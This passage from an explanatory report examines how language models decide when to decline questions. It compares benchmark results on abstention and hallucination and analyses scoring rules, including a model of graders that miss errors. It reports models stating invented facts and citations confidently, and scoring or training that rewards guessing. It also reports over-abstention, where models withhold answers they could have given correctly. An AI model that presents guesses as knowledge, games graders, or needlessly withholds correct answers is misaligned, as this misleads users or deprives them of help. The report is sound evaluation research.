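*AbstentionBench* is the broadest test of abstention across subjects. To build it, researchers at Meta reviewed 82 datasets, kept 17 and made three more by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. Replies that expressed uncertainty or added caveats counted as abstentions, so some of the abstentions were hedges. The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

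Recall ranged from almost 100% on a set of questions nobody can answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of clinical questions that can lack needed details. Average recall was similar for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models had 24% lower recall on average than the chat models they were built from, with losses even in mathematics and science. These models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reasoning models could recognise the flaws in a question and still fail to abstain.

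Only one of the benchmark's six categories, questions whose answers have changed since training, comes close to testing gaps in a model's own knowledge. On FreshQA, which contains these questions, more accurate models tended to abstain less.

Pan and colleagues tested three leading models from late 2025 on one dataset from each category. The table compares these models' recall with that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model the team trained with TIAR.

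| Reason to abstain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Llama 8B with TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 100% | 96% | 83% | 100% |
| Unclear intention | 100% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| Matter of viewpoint | 86% | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| Answer has changed | 73% | 36% | 20% | 71% |
| Missing detail | 62% | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| False premise | 56% | 59% | 67% | 52% |

The leading models still failed to abstain on about a third of the questions with a missing detail and a third or more of those with a false premise. They differed most on questions whose answers had changed, where Claude abstained more than three times as often as Gemini. But Gemini was also the most accurate on the questions in that set that it should answer. If the labels are older than the model, Gemini may have learned the new answers and been marked wrong for giving them. The percentages are also consistent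 with samples of only 14 to 56 questions per row, so small differences mean little.

After training on ordinary factual questions, the small Llama model comes close to the leading models in most rows. But the comparison does not include the model's results before that training, so it is unclear how much the training contributed.

### What one arithmetic problem can teach

Li and Gu (2026) test transfer more cleanly in *AbstentionOPSD*, where they use a single problem to train a model to abstain. The problem is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, but it gives the rate only for the time after the sixteenth minute. Qwen3 models often noticed that the earlier rate was missing, but assumed one and gave an exact price.

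Li and Gu made two copies of the model. One stayed fixed and was instructed to answer the question if it was answerable and otherwise to abstain. The other had no instruction and wrote 32 replies to the payphone problem at each training step. Training then moved its next-word probabilities closer to those of the instructed copy. This took ten steps and needed no correct answers or labels.

The test covered 744 questions in mathematics, history and graduate-level science. After training, the share of unanswerable questions that the 4-billion-parameter version handled correctly rose from 47% to 86%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 91% to 87%. On the unanswerable science questions, abstention almost tripled, to 72.5%. The 8-billion-parameter version improved by about as much.

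The gain disappeared when Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the training problem, but most of it remained when they replaced the problem with short texts that had missing information but no mathematics. The model therefore seems to have learned to act on gaps it could already detect, and this habit carried over to other subjects.

That is encouraging about the threshold for declining, but the test didn't measure how well a model recognizes what it knows. Every unanswerable question lacked information needed for the answer, so a careful reader could spot the problem without knowing the subject. The hemin question isn't missing any information, so a model could do well on this test and still invent the dose.

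### Invented names and obscure facts

Some researchers test gaps in knowledge by asking about things that do not exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (Münch, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on 200 invented names for bacteria. Some were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", some were mock Latin, and others combined a real genus or species name with an invented one, such as "Mycobacterium ferrum". Each model had to rate its knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or reply "NA" if the name was not a recognised species.

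Models reported some knowledge of a nonexistent species in 33.6% of 11,399 replies. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5 nano, 2.5% for GPT-5 and 92% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Allowing "NA" as an answer did not always prevent this. An older Llama model with 8 billion parameters rated 98% of the invented species under a short prompt and 97.5% when told to use "NA" for unrecognised names. The rate fell to 74% when the prompt also gave concrete criteria for each rating level, such as the number of scientific articles on the species.

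GPT-5 nano's result partly reflects general caution. When 22 of the models rated 3,884 real species, GPT-5 nano replied "NA" about twice as often as most of the others. A model that always replied "NA" would score perfectly on the invented names.

The ratings of real species are closer to what a doctor or researcher needs. Münch and colleagues compared them with the number of Google results for each name. The rank correlation was 0.70 for GPT-4 but only 0.36 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini rated its knowledge as extensive for 1,391 species, compared with 111 for GPT-4. However, the number of Google results reflects how much people have written about a species, so it can't show whether a model has retained a particular fact.

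*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used the same question templates to ask models about invented items and obscure real ones. The real items were artworks by little-known artists in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to abstain when the artwork or paper was invented, and more likely to give a wrong answer when it was real but obscure.

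The researchers suggest that the training data contains nothing about an invented item but enough about an obscure one to make a guess worthwhile. This fits the earlier finding that familiar names suppress refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model that reliably declines questions about invented bacteria will therefore probably be less reliable at declining when it cannot recall the dose of a real drug.

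GPT-5.2 abstained more often with its reasoning mode on than with it off, especially on the obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern. The drop in abstention that *AbstentionBench* found in two reasoning models therefore does not occur in all such models.

### Medicine and law

Medical tests of abstention also tend to make questions unanswerable by removing something. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and a commercial question bank, used GPT-4.1 mini to delete key patient details, and added an option to abstain. Adding this option made models more uncertain than deleting the details did, which suggests that the models responded more to format than to content. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning helped little.

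People then judged abstention to be the right response to 78% of a sample of the altered questions. The models abstained in only 13% of the cases where they should have. When they did abstain, they were right to do so 71% of the time, and Machcha and colleagues conclude from this that unnecessary abstention was rare.

But abstaining at random would have been appropriate 78% of the time. The published percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstention, and 7 abstentions, 5 of which were appropriate. These results give no sign that the models chose well when to abstain, though the sample is too small to show that they chose badly.

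The evidence on law is thinner and concerns unsupported claims rather than refusals. *HalluHard* has 950 opening questions on legal cases, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The assistant has to cite sources for its factual claims. Except on programming questions, an automated judge takes up to five claims from each reply and checks whether the cited sources exist and support them. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time on whether claims were supported.

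The table shows the share of claims that failed either check. For programming, it shows the share of whole replies that used a package or function that does not exist.

| Model | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34% | 74% | 75% | 32% |
| The same, with web search | 36% | 49% | 53% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 86% | 84% | 26% |
| The same, with web search | 33% | 29% | 30% | 29% |

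These figures, which Fan and colleagues call hallucination rates, are not comparable with the rates in *AA-Omniscience* because they also include true claims with bad citations. The models could still have left out details they could not support or said they were unsure of a source. Without search, they made an unsupported claim about medicine roughly three-quarters of the time or more.

The lower rates for law may reflect the type of question rather than better knowledge of law. Many of the legal questions are exam problems about general rules, such as whether a witness's statement is admissible, while the medical questions come from individual guidelines. A solicitor's question about one obscure judgment may be closer in difficulty to the medical questions.

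In the subjects that required citations, the share of unsupported claims also rose over the conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared later. A model that fails to abstain once may therefore reuse its own guess as if it were established.

### Questions from current research

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on questions without a visible fault. They used language models to draw 194 questions from research papers on the Arctic. Each question had one correct option, three false ones and "I abstain from answering". In a second version of each question, another false option replaced the correct one. Eight models, all using high reasoning effort, answered each version three times.

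Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as wrong if the correct option is present, even when the model has never learned the finding. Each model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer is more informative, and readers can calculate it from the published figures to within about a point. The first four columns of results cover the version with a correct option.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy | Abstained with no correct option |
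|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 92% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 70% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 19% | 41% | 68% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 21% | 49% | 59% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57% | 37% | 6% | 60% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 59% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 58% | 2% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52% | 48% | 0% | 52% | 2% |

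Astra had the most false abstentions but also the best net score, 31. Terra, which always answered, scored 4. Astra gave far fewer right answers than the models that seldom abstained, so it probably withheld some it could have given, but it made very few errors. Many doctors would accept that trade if it behaved the same way on questions about drug doses. Sonnet 5 abstained on almost half the questions and was right no more often on the rest than Gemini, so frequent abstention alone is not evidence that a model abstains on the questions it would get wrong.

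OpenAI's three models span the whole range from 0% to 63%, although all reasoned at length before answering. Whether a model abstains on specialist questions now seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on whether it reasons before answering.

The second version gives a reason for caution about Astra's 92%. Removing the correct option raised its abstention rate by 11 points, but also raised its wrong answers from 3% to 26%. If Astra's correct answers in the first version had reflected reliable knowledge of the findings, it should have rejected the false options and abstained. It may often have picked the most plausible option. It may also have abstained less because the abstention option did not say "none of these". Across the eight models, removing the correct option raised abstention by an average of only 5 points, and the increase was clearly greater than chance only for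 Astra and Fable.

No specialist checked the questions, so some options marked as false may be true. The models could also compare answer options, which a doctor's question does not include. Still, of these tests, this one is closest to the hemin case, because its questions have answers and their wording does not show whether a model knows those answers.

### When the assistant can search

Many assistants now search the web or a document collection before they answer, so a model that cannot recall the hemin dose can find it in a guideline. It then has to judge whether the pages it found answer the question, concern the right drug and patient, and are up to date. A model trained to abstain when answering from memory has not been trained to make these judgments.

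Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. For each unanswerable question, they looked for an answerable one of similar length and meaning. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 56% to 69% but lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from about 54% to 48%.

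Most of that fall comes from Hermes 3, a model with 3 billion parameters, which dropped from 61% to 28%. The other eight fell by an average of 2.5 points, and Kimi K2 abstained slightly more often with search. Search therefore did limited harm to abstention in the larger models, though it was poor to begin with. When the researchers let the reasoning model o4-mini search more, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while its abstention kept declining.

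The contents of the retrieved pages mattered much more. The models abstained on 16–20% of unanswerable questions when a search returned only pages that seemed to support an answer, and on 89–99% when it returned only pages indicating that there was none. Pages indicating that there was no answer made up just 13–22% of the results, since people mostly write about what they know.

Gaps in a specialist literature are harder still to detect. For an open question such as the cause of chronic porphyria symptoms, a search can find a review stating that the cause is unclear. But if the collection lacks a rare drug's dose, probably no page in it mentions the omission. The model has to detect the gap from several pages about the drug that leave out the dose. The test by Xie and colleagues does not cover this case, because its unanswerable questions concern unknown answers, false premises and missing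 context.

Instructions can help in some cases. Showing the models examples of appropriate abstention raised their average abstention rate from 50% to 63% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 2 points. Adding artificial documents stating that a question had no answer raised the abstention rate by less than 4 points, partly because the search rarely ranked them highly. GPT-4o mini also abstained less often after a run of answerable questions in the same conversation, so it may be less likely to abstain when a specialist has already been getting good answers.

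Search can also make an unsupported answer look better. On the research questions in *HalluHard*, search cut GPT-5.2's rate of false or incorrect references from 28% to 6%, but the cited sources still did not support 52% of its claims. This was partly because models could not open many papers' PDFs, so they filled in details of documents they had found but not read. A doctor who follows the link in such an answer will find a real guideline on porphyria, and has to read it to discover that it doesn't give the dose.

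## What declining costs in helpfulness and gains in honesty

An assistant that replied "I couldn't find the dose" would have saved that doctor the reading. But an assistant that says so whenever it has doubts will also withhold doses it had right, so honesty seems to come at the expense of helpfulness. The argument that the two conflict has four premises:

1. An honest assistant declines when it is unsure.
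2. Declining gives the user nothing.
3. Some of the answers an assistant withholds would have been right.
4. An assistant can give fewer wrong answers only by declining more.

If all four are true, every gain in honesty costs some help.

Honesty requires an assistant not to present a guess as knowledge, but it doesn't require the assistant to decline. "Probably one year, about 60%" is an honest answer if 60% is the model's real confidence. Declining can even be dishonest. A model that is 95% sure of the time limit for a libel claim and replies "I don't know" misrepresents its knowledge, much as it would by stating a guess as fact. The reason to decline at 60% is that this particular reader could be harmed by acting on a wrong answer, which is a judgement about what helps them.

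How helpful it is to decline depends on what the model would have said instead. If a doctor asks for a dose of hemin, "I don't know" is worse than the right dose but better than a wrong one, because the doctor will keep looking. The model can also give the part of the answer it does know, or name a source for the rest.

Assistants that abstain withhold some right answers because no method described so far separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding about half the right answers. Any assessment of abstention has to weigh this loss against the number of errors avoided.

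The last premise is false, because it assumes that the model's knowledge and judgement stay the same.

### Two ways to make fewer errors

In the opening example, Model B declined 40 questions, 6 of which it would have got right. The table shows how three changes would affect the model.

| Change to Model B | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 18 | 40 |
| It lowers its threshold until it answers everything | 48 | 52 | 0 |
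| It judges better which 60 questions to answer | 48 | 12 | 40 |
| It learns the answers to 10 questions it got wrong | 52 | 8 | 40 |

Lowering the threshold adds 6 right answers and 34 wrong ones, so it helps only users for whom errors do little harm. The other two changes help everyone because they increase right answers and reduce wrong ones. Honesty and helpfulness conflict only in the choice of threshold for an otherwise fixed model.

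A new model usually differs from the old one in all of these ways at once. To tell them apart, a developer has to count right and wrong answers separately. If both rise, the model may only have become more willing to guess. If right answers rise while wrong ones fall, more willingness to guess cannot be the whole explanation.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included a question about where the user had seen the abbreviation. The researchers compare the models to students taking an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

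The argument about tests is the same as the earlier one about two-valued rewards in training. Some possible answer always has a chance of being right, so when a test scores both abstentions and wrong answers as 0, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however small that chance is. The same applies to a reply that asks for clarification, if the grader also scores it as 0.

The researchers examined ten tests that feed prominent leaderboards to see how common such grading is. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it may still favour guessing. WildBench uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, a faulty repair and an admission of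 uncertainty count equally as failures.

Results from two small OpenAI models show how this affects rankings. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first ran the test without mentioning the scoring, then told the models that only right answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
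|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Make your best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Make your best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gives 56 more wrong answers per 100 questions. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy without it came from declining questions rather than from being less able to answer them.

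The two GPT-5-mini rows also show that, by declining most questions, the model lost about 6 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones. The lost answers were about a quarter of those it would otherwise have got right, but only about 9% of the guesses it withheld. Abstaining is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

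The proof about scores is hard to dispute, but the claim that such scores cause hallucinations to persist is less certain because it depends on how developers use them. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, algorithms and finished models by their test scores, and that adding more hallucination tests will not help while the main tests reward guessing. They did not measure how much the scores influence these choices. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its refusals lowered its accuracy, so developers can resist the pressure to maximize scores.

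### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a test's scoring in the question, a format they call an open rubric. They tried it in the SimpleQA experiment with four leading models. Each model answered twice, and the system withheld the answer if the model judged its two attempts inconsistent.

They first ran this consistency check without mentioning scoring. The table gives percentages of all questions, with wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

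| Model | Right without check | Right with check | Wrong without check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check prevented roughly two to four errors for every right answer it withheld. Most people asking specialist questions would accept that trade-off. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason to leave the check out.

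The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, offering models 0, 50, 75 or 90% of the credit for a right answer if they abstained. This is equivalent to penalizing errors. For example, if a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, subtracting 0.75 from each and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3. The four versions correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, and the models declined more often as the penalty rose. The table shows the average score per question, multiplied by 100, for the two lowest penalties.

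| Model | Penalty 0, without check | Penalty 0, with check | Penalty 1, without check | Penalty 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 73 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 47 | 14 | 17 |

The check now raised every score, including at penalties of 3 and 9, so a developer competing on these scores would have a reason to adopt it. The improvement at a penalty of 1 also shows that better judgement can help a model already trying to decline at the right times.

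At a penalty of 0, the instructions told the models never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with one that picked the better of the two answers. The gain of one or two points therefore came from a second attempt, not from abstention. It is reasonable for a system to stop declining when errors carry no penalty, but this result is not evidence that a system can decline questions without becoming less helpful.

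Stating the penalty changed the models' behaviour even without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. Stating that errors carried no penalty raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, so it had been declining about a fifth of the questions it could answer correctly. The models still answered too often at penalties of 3 and 9.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. A doctor asking for the dose of hemin, for example, would not add that a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that follows a stated threshold perfectly may still choose a poor one when none is given, because it must then judge how serious an error would be. In the researchers' examples, inventing the meaning of an abbreviation does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, and overstating that limit on a sign is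 worse than making a small mistake while helping a student.

Open rubrics therefore test only part of what an assistant needs. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with hidden penalties suited to each question could measure the rest, though they warn that harms are hard to assess. For a specialist product, a simpler partial solution is to write the penalty into the assistant's standing instructions. A hospital could do this so that no doctor has to mention it. This would work only if the model follows the instruction, but Mohamadi and colleagues found that leading models of 2025 almost never abstained on school mathematics, even when the penalty for an error was as high as 100 points.

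### Current models on AA-Omniscience

The questions in AA-Omniscience are closer to those specialists ask. They cover business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis used a language model to write the questions from authoritative sources, aiming for ones that only an expert could answer. Each has a single short answer, such as a name, a date or a number.

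The company introduced v1.1 of the test in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, added new ones and corrected faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to the company's description of its methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the new version has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once, without tools.

The scoring lies between the two kinds Kalai and colleagues compared. In the original version, the instructions ranked admitting ignorance above giving a wrong answer but did not specify by how much. The net score sets the break-even point for answering at 50%. Partly correct answers count as 0, like abstentions.

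In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By December 2026, the top score was 67, for Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This is a large improvement, since most models score lower on v1.1 than on the earlier version.

The table compares Fable 5.2 with three other models. The figures for the others come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The share of wrong answers and Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy are calculated from the published scores. The last column combines abstentions and partly correct answers.

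| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max effort) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 4.5% | 11% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 50% |

Fable 5.2 gives 21 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 7.5 more wrong ones. Carbon therefore scores higher only if one wrong answer does more harm than about 2.8 right answers do good. The next table shows the scores at four penalties for wrong answers.

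| Model | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | **79** | **67** | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | **45** | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 42 | **30** |

At a penalty of 3, the scores of Fable, Carbon and Argon are so close that rounding could change their order. Fable is the better choice for a student revising for an exam. For questions about drug doses, where the penalty may be 9 or more, Argon is the better choice because it is more cautious, even though it is right far less often than Fable. Carbon's hallucination rate at medium effort is also about 4%, so users may be able to get some of that caution by changing the effort setting.

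Fable does better than Opus 5.5 at every penalty because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Yet Fable has the higher hallucination rate, because it gave wrong answers to 12 of the 21 questions it did not get right. Someone who chose by hallucination rate alone would pick Opus 5.5, which makes more errors.

Over time, too, Anthropic's models have improved mainly in what they know. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% of questions right and about 31% wrong, for a hallucination rate of 48%. Fable makes far fewer errors, but when it doesn't get a question right, it is more likely than not to give a wrong answer.

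Google's models changed differently. In the 2025 test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was more than three times the lowest rate, Claude 4.5 Haiku's 26%. A year later, Argon's rate was 4%. Google's models also became more accurate, but most of the fall in errors must have come from declining. Moving from Argon to Carbon then added 10 right answers and about 2.5 wrong ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile for anyone who thinks an error matters less than four times as much as a right answer.

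The hallucination rate is meant to discourage bad guesses, but it can lower a model's score on the company's Intelligence Index when the model gives more right answers. The index combines the results of nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of it, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Fable's results contribute 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 points. If it answered another 1% of the questions instead of declining them, and got them all right, its accuracy would rise to 80%. But its errors, 12% of all questions, would then be 60% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and its contribution would fall slightly, to 8.00 + 2.00 = 10.00.

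Jackson and colleagues suggested the opposite change to the net score, subtracting only half a point for an error. They were concerned that a model that declines everything would rank near the top, but this no longer applies now that the best score is 67. A smaller penalty would also lower the break-even point to 33%, further from what a doctor needs.

The test has its own limits. It is in English, and many of its sources come from the United States and Britain. GPT-5 wrote and filtered the original questions, so they may favor related models. Overall scores can hide differences between fields. In 2025, Grok 4 did best in health, while Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, so a hospital should look at the health results first.

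### The fallback behind Fable's score

Artificial Analysis labels Fable's results "default fallback" because another model may have answered some of the questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but that Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Automated filters check each request, and a less capable Claude model may answer those they flag.

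According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged biology questions currently go to Claude Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity questions go to Claude Opus 4.8. The filters are deliberately broad and cover much of toxicology and drug design, so they could plausibly catch some of the test's health and science questions. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice and the name of the model that replied.

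The best available indication of the scale comes from an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index, mostly science questions, went to the fallback. Artificial Analysis counted those answers in Fable's score. If the share were the same on AA-Omniscience, and the fallback got 30 percentage points fewer of those questions right, Fable's accuracy would be about 2.4 points lower than without the filters, which would hardly change the comparison with Carbon.

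Using a fallback can matter much more in a single field. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was 93% with the fallback and 56% when Vals AI counted each blocked request as a failure. The blocked requests were safety refusals, and the model might well have known the answers. Under AA-Omniscience's grading instructions, any refusal counts the same as "I don't know", so without the fallback, blocked questions could make a model look better at recognising the limits of its knowledge than it is.

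### Developers' rules and the scores they publish

Kalai and colleagues, who include OpenAI researchers, call the ranking of answers in OpenAI's Model Spec vague because it does not specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The ranking is the same whether the penalty for an error is a hundredth of the credit for a right answer or a hundred times that credit. Under the first penalty, a model should answer whenever it is more than 1% confident, and under the second, only when it is more than 99% confident. Two models could therefore both follow the ranking while one guesses at nearly everything and the other declines nearly everything.

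The scores that developers publish can fill part of this gap. Developers usually release a system card or model card with a new model, describing its abilities and test results. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 for the net score, which implies a threshold of 50%. They consider that better than the 0% implied by accuracy, though not right for every use. Google's 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results on GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench and other tests that give no credit for declining.

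A hospital needs to know more than a model's net score. Argon scored 46 with 48% right and 2% wrong, but a model with 73% right and 27% wrong would get the same score. Developers should therefore report right, wrong and declined answers separately for each field. They should also rerun the test with an instruction to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did, because the change in right answers gives an estimate of over-abstention.

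### People with nobody else to ask

If an AI assistant declines a doctor's question, the doctor can call a pharmacist instead. A threshold for declining chosen with that doctor in mind could leave other users worse off, such as someone who believes a newspaper has libelled them but cannot afford a solicitor and may have nobody else to ask.

The earlier payoff rule can take this into account, because it allows for the value of abstaining. Suppose that after a refusal, a person ends up acting on the right answer with probability q and on a wrong one otherwise. If an error costs L, the refusal is then worth

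a = q − (1 − q)L.

Putting this into the threshold formula, (L + a)/(1 + L), gives q. The harm from an error cancels out because the person risks that same harm either way. The assistant should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the source the person would otherwise use.

Declining a question because the stakes are high makes sense only if it leads the person to a safer source. Suppose someone asks about the time limit for a libel claim and would otherwise rely on a friend who has a 30% chance of knowing it. An assistant that is 60% sure of its answer should give it, even if missing the deadline would be a disaster. If the person could instead reach a free advice service that is right 95% of the time, the assistant should decline and refer them to it.

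This calculation assumes that the person will act on some answer. A relative who cannot find out the dose of hemin will probably not give any, and the hospital will treat the patient. Refusing to answer then prevents an error, rather than leaving the relative to get a wrong answer elsewhere, so it still matters how much harm an error would do. But doing nothing is not always safe. Someone who puts off a libel claim because they can't find out the deadline may lose it, as may someone who gets the deadline wrong.

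People who can't reach an expert may still have another good source. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people without AI could search the web and answered 74% of yes-or-no medical questions correctly. An assistant with a 60% chance of being right would have been less reliable than their own search. Answers about rare diseases or obscure deadlines may be harder to find, and q will be lower for people who read English poorly or have little time. The assistant usually can't observe any of this, but it can ask whether the person can contact a pharmacist or an advice service.

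### What a refusal can contain

A referral raises q, so the assistant should decline more often when it can offer one. If "I don't know" leaves a person with a 30% chance of finding the right time limit, and naming a free advice service raises that to 80%, the assistant's threshold for answering should also rise from 30% to 80%. The referral only helps if the person can use it. "Consult a solicitor" adds nothing for someone who can't afford one, but a pointer to the Limitation Act, which is free to read online, might help.

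A partial answer can help in a similar way. A model that has not retained the dose of hemin may still reliably describe the treatment as intravenous, dosed by body weight and usually given once a day. A doctor who reads this knows what to look up and what to have ready. The reply should make clear that the dose is missing, so that nobody mistakes the rest for a complete answer.

Current tests give little or no credit for useful refusals. Models taking AA-Omniscience are told to give just the answer, with no explanation, which leaves no room for a referral. In one example from the grader's instructions, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment, a well-known puzzle in the theory of knowledge. The model replies that it does not know, but that the answer could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, and a philosopher could check both names in minutes. The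 grader has to mark the reply "not attempted", so it earns the same score as a bare "I don't know". A developer who trains a model to maximise this score has no incentive to make its refusals useful.

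## What graders without expertise reward

The grader for AA-Omniscience has a reference answer for each question, so it can identify wrong answers. When developers train on questions without reference answers, the reward comes from people, a reward model, or another language model acting as a judge.

Suppose one of these graders compares two replies to a question about the dose of hemin, a drug for porphyria. The first recommends 10 milligrams per kilogram a day in a fluent paragraph on heme production and intravenous treatment, and the second says "I don't know". A pharmacist would recognize the dose as an overdose and prefer the second reply. A grader who has never heard of porphyria would notice only that the first reply answers the question and the second doesn't.

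### The undetected-error model

The earlier payoff rule gives 1 for a right answer, a for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. It assumes that the grader recognises every wrong answer. Let d be the probability that it does, and suppose that a wrong answer it misses earns 1, like a right one. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns on average

p + (1 − p)(1 − d) − (1 − p)dL = 1 − (1 − p)d(1 + L).

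This is more than a when

p > 1 − (1 − a)/(d(1 + L)).

When d = 1, this is the old threshold, (L + a)/(1 + L). The threshold falls as d falls. Once d is below (1 − a)/(1 + L), even an answer with no chance of being right earns more than a refusal.

For example, a model might have a 40% chance of giving the right hemin dose. Suppose an answer marked right earns 1 point, an answer marked wrong loses 3 (L = 3), and declining earns 0 (a = 0). If a pharmacist grades the model and catches every error, answering earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 on average, so the model should decline. If the grader catches only one wrong dose in five, 48% of answers are wrong but pass and 12% are wrong and caught. Answering then earns (0.4 + 0.48) − 0.12 × 3 = 0.52 on average, so training teaches the model to answer.

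The table shows the answer threshold for three penalties, with abstentions worth 0.

| Penalty L | d = 100% | d = 75% | d = 50% | d = 25% | d = 10% | Guessing always pays if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 67% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 87% | 80% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

The earlier group of eight replies, with two right doses, three refusals and three wrong doses, shows the effect on training. With an answer key, the ternary reward gave each refusal an advantage of +0.16. If the grader marks all three wrong doses as right, each refusal gets −1.29, and every dose, right or wrong, gets +0.77.

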